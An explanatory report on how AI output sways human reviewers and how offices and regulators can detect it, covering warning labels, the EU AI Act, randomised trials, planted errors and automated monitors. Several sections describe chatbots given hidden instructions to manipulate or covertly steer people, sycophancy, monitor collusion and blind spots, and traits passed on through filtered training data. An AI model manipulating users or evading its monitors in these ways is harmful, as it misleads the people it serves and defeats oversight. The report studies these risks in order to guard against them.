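Only the dismissible alerts produced a statistically significant reduction in how many people chose the hotel that the chatbot favoured, which was more expensive and had lower ratings. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13 per cent of people with these alerts. Yet the alerts did not raise people's reported awareness of dark patterns, which they rated as no more present than the unprotected group did. Across all groups, 80 per cent of participants never used the button for flagging a suspicious message.

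Oddly, people saw a dog bark about a dozen times and did not report more manipulation. They may have thought the dog was wrong, and about a third of its alerts did come at points where the script contained no dark pattern. They also had little reason to flag a message the dog had already flagged. As with the banner above Epstein's search results, asking people about manipulation afterwards seems a poor measure of what they saw.

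With only 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot show that dismissible alerts are better than the other methods. All four protected groups followed the chatbot less often than the unprotected one, but the differences among those four could be due to chance. The compliance rate also covers only the choices that the chatbot tried to steer, so it does not show whether the dog discouraged people from following good suggestions.

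### What might explain the different results

| Warning | What it told people | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | The chatbot is an AI | None detected |
| Sycophancy warnings (Ibrahim and colleagues) | It may agree with you when you are wrong | Small at most |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | People can instruct chatbots to persuade, and they may be selective | Roughly halved |
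| Quoted instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | This chatbot will argue for this policy and hide its goal | Roughly halved |
| Dismissible alerts (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | This message may contain this technique | Cut by a quarter |

The persuasion knowledge model explains much of this pattern. The warnings that halved the influence gave people a reason to suspect a motive, and the AI label did not. The sycophancy warnings described a tendency of the chatbot without saying that anyone wanted something from the user. Tailoring is a method rather than a motive, and it was tailoring that Rahman's participants noticed.

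The failed warning about biased autocomplete is harder to fit into this pattern, because it did tell people about a slant. Its failure may be partly statistical, since the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, as could the test of "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop. But a writer who has used an assistant's suggestion also has to discount part of her own essay, which is different from discounting someone else's argument because of who is making it.

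Another possible explanation is that a warning works best when people already want to resist. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against what participants believed, so a participant who became suspicious could fall back on her own opinion. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its user, so she would have to make the case against her own opinion herself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results count somewhat against this explanation, because reading the instructions helped people about equally whether or not they had supported the policy beforehand. But none of the issues in their study concerned a participant's own behaviour, where admitting a mistake is more painful.

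If warnings work better when people have an opinion to fall back on, they will protect the caseworker less than these results suggest, because she has usually formed no view of a claim before she reads the summary. None of the experiments tested a warning on professionals reviewing cases.

Even a successful warning may not improve people's judgement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was supposed to use facts, so some of the 12.6-point shift could have come from people learning something true. If so, the disclosure may have led them to dismiss good evidence along with bad. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this problem and say future work should aim to make people more discerning rather than generally more sceptical.

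### Someone has to know the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had chosen them. A company that sells sponsored recommendations could also quote its chatbot's instructions, but users would have to trust the company to do so honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Many influences arise without anyone instructing the system to produce them. Training on ratings, for example, can make a system's summaries sound more confident without anyone having decided that they should, and the developer may not be aware of the change. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it could not have warned users about the sycophancy because its tests had not measured it. A monitor like the cartoon dog can work without information about the developer's aims, but someone has to give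 it a list of techniques to detect. If a summary gives a missed appointment a full paragraph and a consultant's letter half a line, a monitor that has access only to the summary cannot detect that the letter matters more.

A general warning requires no knowledge of the particular system. But it applies equally to good and bad output, so a caseworker cannot use it to decide which summaries to distrust.

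### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Three provisions of the European Union's 2024 AI Act address unnoticed influence. Article 5 bans certain practices, Article 50 requires labels, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pressed for the broader wording. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, four conditions must all hold:

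1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They therefore decide something that they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

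Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The February 2025 guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes in *Prohibited AI practices*.

The Commission reads the ban broadly in some respects. Its examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too fast to see, although there is little evidence that these change complex behaviour. They also include misdirection, in which a system may "draw attention to specific stimuli or content to prevent noticing other content". A summary that buries the consultant's letter fits this description. The ban can also cover people who know that something is trying to influence them but cannot resist it, so it does not depend on finding out what they noticed, which is hard to do reliably. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation.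 The Commission's guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques because those techniques exploit its training on human feedback.

The harm condition excludes most of the influence measured in experiments. A chatbot that steers someone to a sponsored novel worth less than two dollars to her does no significant harm, even if it hides its purpose well. Covert political argument that moves opinion by one percentage point would probably also fail the third condition, because the Commission distinguishes a substantial impact on behaviour from a minor influence. Poor investment advice might qualify if the losses were large enough.

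When a system manipulates a reviewer, the harm can fall on another person. If a system manipulated the caseworker into wrongly refusing a disability claim, the claimant could lose the money he lives on, while she would lose nothing. The office would still struggle to show that the ban applied. Under the guidelines, a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" does not count as purposefully manipulative if its maker has taken appropriate precautions. A summariser that picked up a slant in training could easily fall into that category.

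The third condition also depends on what people would otherwise have decided, which no individual can report reliably. The Commission requires only that the system is likely or able to change people's behaviour, judged by the circumstances and the available scientific knowledge. It does not require proof that a particular person's behaviour changed. This is sensible, since experiments can estimate such effects.

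### AI labels under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and it also covers AI-generated content, deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Lexgo's *The AI Act's Transparency Obligations* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the duty to mark AI-generated content in a detectable way, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *AI Transparency*.

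Such a label appears to give almost no protection against a persuasive chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the EU's own label design in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty began, and could rule out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a plain AI label in a different country, with a different kind of influence, and it had no effect either.

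Article 50 can still be useful. The European Commission's *Guidelines transparency AI generated content* includes fraud and impersonation, as well as manipulation, among the reasons for the duty. A label can help someone who would otherwise mistake a cloned voice for her son's. It may also help with posts in a feed, where people often cannot tell who or what wrote them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results do not cover that case. But the caseworker already knows that an AI system wrote her summaries, so an AI label would give her no new information.

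Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any targeting that uses personal data. A similar rule for chatbots would tell people whose aim the chatbot serves, but it would not cover aims that nobody has stated.

### The duty to enable reviewers to stay aware

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design and supply a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret or override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

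This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Commission's guidelines classify systems that assess people's entitlement to essential benefits as high-risk, so the duty would not apply to the caseworker's office until December 2027.

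The wording about automation bias refers to awareness of a general tendency. A caseworker could satisfy it by completing a training course and agreeing that people trust computers too much, without knowing that this morning's summary had swayed her. Experience does not seem to help people notice such influence. Requarth describes a study in which estate agents and students valued properties whose listing prices the researchers had altered. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. In another study he describes, people answered law-school test questions with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

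A reminder could still make the caseworker more careful, as Orchinik and Rand's paragraph did for their participants. But she might object more often without getting better at telling good summaries from bad. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 summaries were faulty, and a reminder reversed the drift in the signal detection example, so that she again flagged 80 per cent of faulty summaries instead of 60 per cent, and 20 per cent of sound ones instead of 8 per cent. She would catch 40 faulty summaries instead of 30, but would also flag 190 sound ones instead of 76. The office might think catching ten more errors is worth 114 more wasted checks. If it was short of time, it might also tell her to flag fewer summaries.

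Other parts of Article 14 are stronger than the clause on awareness. They require oversight to be effective and to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This is better than one check, but both people are judging a match the system proposed, so the same misleading resemblance could fool both.

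### Whether the law should require human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, made the best-known case against mandates for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, since they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. The policies also lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame her when something goes wrong, although the people who chose and built the system had more control over the outcome.

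Green would put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Germany, makes a similar complaint about the false comfort of oversight in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

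The evidence since 2022 supports a weaker form of Green's first point. Reviewers are often poor at catching an AI system's errors, but they catch some, as the radiologists did. Besides requiring a person to be vigilant, a mandate requires the provider to build in a way to override or stop the system, and a caseworker can cite it if her manager objects to the time she spends on a file. Without a mandate, a claimant might have nobody to ask for a second look.

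Whether a mandate does more good than harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, caseworkers working alone get 25 wrong, the AI system alone gets 50 wrong, and the system with a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors gets 30 wrong. If the office would otherwise have let the system decide alone, the mandate prevents 20 errors. But if the office would otherwise have kept its caseworkers, and adopted the system only because a human would check it, the mandate adds five errors. Under Green's proposal, the office would have to measure all three error rates before it bought the system.

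## Detecting influence by experiment and outside review

A benefits office can test whether an AI system sways its caseworkers without having to ask them. It can show the system's summary with some claims, chosen at random, withhold it from the others, and compare the decisions. If caseworkers refuse 70 of every 100 borderline claims with the summary and 50 without it, the summary has added 20 refusals per 100, even though no caseworker could identify which ones.

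### Why random assignment works

A coin toss does not depend on how strong a claim is or who handles it. With enough claims, the two sets will contain about the same mix of strong and weak cases, tired and alert caseworkers, and everything else that affects a decision, including things nobody recorded. If the decisions still differ by more than chance would explain, the summary must have caused the difference.

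Comparisons without randomisation can give badly wrong results. In PRAIM, the German breast-screening study, radiologists chose whether to read each X-ray with AI-supported software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that they could already see the AI's verdict, normal or not normal, in their list of cases. Some radiologists read the "normal" X-rays in the AI software and switched to other software for the rest. This would put more healthy women in the AI group regardless of how the AI affected anyone's judgement, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

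In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) ranks five ways of studying influence from least to most demanding: checks on whether a model refuses to influence people, simulated conversations with an artificial user, attacks by expert testers, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised trials with people. The first two are the most common, but they show only what a model writes. How much the text influences someone also depends on who they are, what they already believed and how long they have been using the system. Gausen's team therefore treats randomised trials as the standard for measuring effects on people, and has studied nearly 100,000 participants.

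A trial measures an average effect, which can hide how much the effect varies between people. In the product-review experiment by Wang and colleagues, about half of the ratings did not change after people read the AI summary. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a minority moved a long way. If a summary pushes some caseworkers towards refusal and as many towards approval, the refusal rate will not change.

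### How many people it takes

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of experiments to clear that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So the effect, *d*, must equal 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives

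*n* per group = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The single open conversation in the eight-week political experiment had an effect of 0.36, which would take 121 people per group to detect. The covert argument's effect was about a tenth as large, at 0.034, so detecting it would take about a hundred times as many people, or roughly 13,600 per group.

Measuring people beforehand can greatly reduce the required sample. Adjusting for an earlier measure that has a correlation of *r* with the outcome multiplies the sample by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the 13,600 to about 2,600. Political attitudes can be stable enough to give a correlation that high, but a caseworker decides each claim only once, so the office would have to use a weaker predictor, such as a score for the strength of the medical evidence.

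A similar formula works for yes-or-no decisions. To detect a rise in refusals from 50 to 70 per cent, the office needs about 90 claims in each group. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 per cent would take about 9,800. A national agency might handle that many in a few weeks, but a small office might never. The company that supplies the system to hundreds of offices could detect a slant that none of its customers could find alone.

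These figures assume that the office randomises individual claims. But a caseworker who reads summaries in the morning may apply the same standards to claims she decides without one in the afternoon, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Randomising caseworkers instead of claims avoids this but requires more claims, because decisions by the same person resemble each other, and 50 claims from one caseworker therefore provide less information than 50 claims from 50 people. If each caseworker decides 50 claims and the correlation between decisions by the same caseworker is 0.05, the required number of claims rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, from 90 per group to about 310. That is six or seven caseworkers per group, but the office would want more, because one unusually strict person could distort the result.

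### Keeping a comparison group

A one-off trial goes out of date when the developer updates the system. A *holdout group* solves this by keeping a small random share of cases or people away from the system for as long as it is in use. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a month and sends 5 per cent of them to caseworkers without a summary. If about half of all claims end in refusal, the office could reliably detect a shift in the refusal rate of about six percentage points with a month's data, and about two with a year's.

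The office could also randomise the order, so that some caseworkers read the file before the summary. Everyone would still get the summary, and the comparison would show whether reading it first matters, as it did for Wang's shoppers. It would not reveal an influence that is equally strong in both orders, because both groups read the summary.

Researchers can separate the influence of an AI system's output from the influence of knowing its source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed X-rays from 220 women on which a first reader had already marked suspicious areas. For half of the cases, they did not know whether the first reader was a radiologist or an AI. Comparing the two halves can show whether the label "AI" changes their response. But they saw the marks in both halves, so none of them was an unexposed reviewer.

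Finding an influence does not show that it is harmful. The extra 20 refusals might be correct decisions on claims that caseworkers without the summary wrongly approved. To find out, the office needs a measure of the right answer, such as the verdict of a panel that has not seen the system's output on those claims.

It also needs to compare the caseworker and system together with each of them working alone, as Green's proposal would require. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a study of melanoma diagnosis in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. With AI support they scored 0.084 higher than they did alone, but 0.021 lower than the AI alone. The gap between supported clinicians and the AI alone was just short of significance, but when the AI also gave explanations, it grew to 0.033 and was clearly significant. Both versions would have looked successful in a trial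 that compared clinicians only with their unaided selves. In a coding benchmark, by contrast, people working with an AI agent solved 31 per cent of tasks, compared with 19 per cent for people alone and under 1 per cent for the agent alone.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An office can also try to protect the reviewer's judgement by making her reach one before she sees the system's answer. This is one of several *cognitive forcing* designs, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

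*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on AI advice. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and it identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

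| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. It made no detectable difference overall, which suggests that people did worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that they then found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People tended to do worse on the AI's wrong answers when they liked and trusted the system more. The benefits of forcing were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs,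 so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second delay.

A trial with doctors found no overall advantage in making a diagnosis before consulting an AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could consult it from the start. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the chat and revised them after reading the AI's response. Graders who did not know who had written each answer gave the AI-first group 85 per cent on average and the doctor-first group 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The doctor-first group had scored 75 per cent before seeing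 the AI's response, and the AI alone scored 87 per cent.

Relying heavily on an AI that good is a sensible way to get a high score. The trial did not separately test how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes, which is where Buçinca's participants benefited. But in 8 per cent of the doctor-first cases, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell after the doctor consulted the AI.

The trial also found that doctors influenced the AI. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, which were in the same message. In a sample of responses checked later, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases where it had been shown them, compared with 3 per cent where it had not seen any doctor's answers. A doctor whose answers had been shown to the AI would think she had received a second opinion when the AI had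 partly repeated her own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same risk in its title. Telling the AI to analyse the case first is evidently not enough, so the software should withhold the reviewer's answer until the AI has finished.

Judging first does not keep the final decision independent either. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who first made their own diagnosis then converged strongly on the AI's. However, the study had only 11 physicians, and different ones worked in each arrangement. Confidence may offer some protection. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found in a small study of visual puzzles that the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by about 42 per cent with each extra point of confidence on a five-point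 scale. The analysis was unplanned and included 27 people, and the confident ones may simply have had better reasons for their answers.

The main value of a first judgement may be as a record. If the software saves it, the office can see how far each reviewer moved. Researchers call the usual measure the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI's estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 50, the pathologist has given the AI a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave it an average weight of 0.51. The study describes this as moderate anchoring, but averaging the two estimates is the best policy if they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. The study also found that the AI's influence grew under time pressure,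 which is more worrying because time pressure does not make the AI more accurate.

To detect a bias that a reviewer has already absorbed from the system, the office would have to compare her first judgements with those of colleagues who have not used the system.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airports already do this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and the software measures how many they detect. Clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose results are known only to the assessor.

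In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose the same test for the staff who review AI agents at the leading AI companies. These companies use AI monitors to check their agents' work, and people see less than 0.01 per cent of it. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Outside testers, including Apollo, have planted failures to see what the monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues would also plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how often managers reject them. They cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

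The office can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones get through. Suppose it plants 40 errors in the summaries a caseworker checks, and she catches 30 of them, along with 15 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, she caught about three-quarters of the real ones too, so there were about 20 and she missed about five. This estimate is rough, because with only 40 planted errors her true detection rate could plausibly be from 60 to 86 per cent. The office also has to count how many sound summaries she flags.

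The office could test for influence specifically by combining planted errors with random assignment. It could give some caseworkers a summary that leaves out a decisive letter and give others only the file. If 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second reach the right decision, the summary has misled a fifth of the first group. Detecting that difference would take about 80 decisions in each group.

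The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare target letters among similar shapes. Planting extra targets made the students better at finding the real ones without increasing false alarms. A second experiment used two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, people found more of that kind but no more of the other.

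Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people looked first at items that resembled the more frequently planted target. They did not search more thoroughly, inspecting about 17 of the 24 items on displays without a target whether or not the session included planted ones. An office that planted only wrong dates might therefore train its caseworkers to look for wrong dates, and its figures would improve while they still missed omitted letters.

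Omissions are harder to plant, but they make a better test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by inserting ten errors into each of ten scientific papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the AI models found them all. To make errors that were harder to find, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. For example, they removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

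Reviewers who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, so planted errors probably overstate everyday performance.

### Counting manipulation and measuring its effect

One could inspect the AI system's output for signs of manipulation instead of examining the reviewer. The largest test of whether such signs predict influence is the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

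1. Participants stated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy.
2. A third of them read cards arguing for one side. The others discussed the topic with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For half of these, the instructions also told it to use manipulative techniques.
3. Participants gave their opinion again, and then had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus as a donation.
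4. For the policy conversations, another AI model counted how many of the chatbot's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or invented urgency.

The experiment measured the chatbot's use of manipulative cues separately from its effect on people. The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions about policy or persuaded them to act, and both did better than the cards on most of these measures. The instructions to manipulate made more difference on other topics. They strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements.

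Individual cues were no better as a guide. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those where the chatbot disparaged a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. The chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these correlations do not show that fear backfires. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

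The study's cards were one-sided too, so it measured only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not the chatbot's whole influence. Some of the change may have been legitimate persuasion, because the chatbot could also give people facts and good reasons.

Even so, the results suggest that influence is hard to detect from transcripts alone. A monitor can count the cues on its list, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation attempts are worth preventing even when they fail. But a low count does not show that a system has little influence, and halving the count might not reduce its influence at all. The bookshop chatbots, for instance, steered people largely by describing the alternatives flatly, which is not one of the eight cues.

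### What automated monitors can and cannot catch

AI monitors are still useful because they can read every message in time to intervene, which no human reviewer could do. The cartoon watchdog that interrupted a manipulative chatbot reduced how often people followed the chatbot.

A monitor needs access to the evidence as well as to the text it is checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked financial drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another company or an earlier period. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the original accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. Likewise, a monitor that could read the claimant's whole file might notice that the summary had left out a consultant's letter, though it would still have to judge whether the letter mattered.

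Monitors may also share the weaknesses of the systems they check. Pistillo and colleagues list shared blind spots and collusion among the risks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models caught surprisingly different errors, which is a good reason to use several. But adding monitors helps much less if they fail on the same cases, as human reviewers might if they had all read the same misleading summary.

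Inspecting a text may not reveal every influence it carries. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also became fonder of owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models came from the same starting model, and filtering the data did not remove it. This is evidence about models, not people. For developers, it means that testing a trained model's behaviour is safer than assuming its AI-generated training data is harmless when inspection finds nothing wrong.

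### Showing people what the AI decided

Other tools try to make users more aware of the AI's part in their work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, software that breaks a finished piece of work into specific requirements and traces each one back through the conversation. If a user asks for a day's itinerary in Manhattan and the chatbot suggests a rest stop after lunch, the user set the overall goal but the chatbot introduced that requirement. CoTrace also records indirect influence, such as when a user adds a requirement in response to the chatbot's draft.

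In 638 real conversations, the models contributed between 11 and 26 per cent of the decisions about what the work should achieve. Their share was larger for specific details than for overall aims. So a user who remembers being in charge may have set the goal, but the model may have decided much of the content.

Kim and colleagues then showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations. The participants' ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale, and some said they would change how they wrote instructions. A study of ten people is only a promising pilot. The participants may also have deferred to the tool, which itself relies on AI models to identify who influenced whom. The tool was over 90 per cent accurate in manual checks, but they could assess only what appears in the transcript, not what the user would have wanted without the AI.

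Wang and colleagues suggest a different kind of feedback, in which people learn afterwards which source moved their judgement and compare it with the one they had called most helpful. An office that saved its caseworkers' first judgements could do this. To give a caseworker something specific to investigate, it could tell her, for example, that she had changed her mind after reading the summary in 30 of her last 100 claims, and had moved towards refusal in 26 of those.

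### When there is nobody left to compare

Experiments work best before everyone has adopted a system. Once all the caseworkers have used the summaries for years, the office can still withhold the summaries on some claims, but it can no longer find experienced caseworkers whose standards the system has not influenced. New recruits would not have used the summaries, but they would lack experience. A holdout group that works without the summaries from the first day avoids this problem, provided its members do not pick up the system's influence from colleagues who use it.

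Slow effects are especially hard to detect. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, a change that a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking it less carefully, and the rate of agreement alone cannot show which. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too blunt a measure to show whether the radiologists were missing more of the AI's errors.

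Effects can also diverge over time. Gausen reports a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which those talking to companionable chatbots sought them out more but enjoyed the conversations less. The researchers would have missed this if they had measured only enjoyment or only use. An experiment can't detect a change in an outcome that nobody measured. For example, an office that tracks only refusals will not learn that its caseworkers have started writing colder letters.

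### Access to company data

AI companies and online platforms can run these experiments most easily, since they control who sees what and already record how people respond. Outsiders mostly depend on what those companies and platforms choose to share. Pistillo and colleagues point out that in the most extensive independent assessment so far of how AI is speeding up research at an AI company, most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

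The European Union has gone furthest in giving researchers a right to data. Under its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 give the results of companies' own tests of new features as an example of what researchers can request. These results could reveal influence that a company has measured but not published. However, the right does not oblige a company to run an experiment, and it would not normally cover the software that a benefits office buys.

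### The ethics of covert experiments

Telling people exactly what an experiment is testing can change how they behave. But keeping it from them, as Facebook did in its 2012 experiment on users' emotions, means influencing them without their knowledge, which is the problem under study. Akbulut and colleagues used a compromise common in psychology. Their participants agreed to take part in a study but didn't know that the charities, investment funds and supplements in it were invented. An ethics committee led by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

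Another problem with oversight experiments is that the person at risk is usually not the one being tested. A caseworker can agree to receive occasional faulty summaries without being told which ones they are. But the claimant has not agreed to anything, and he could lose his benefits if nobody catches a planted error. Airports avoid this problem by telling the screener at once that the weapon she spotted was fictitious. The office would have to use invented claims or correct every planted error before a decision took effect. Withholding the AI summary from a random share of real claims is easier to justify, as long as nobody yet knows whether claimants are better off with it.
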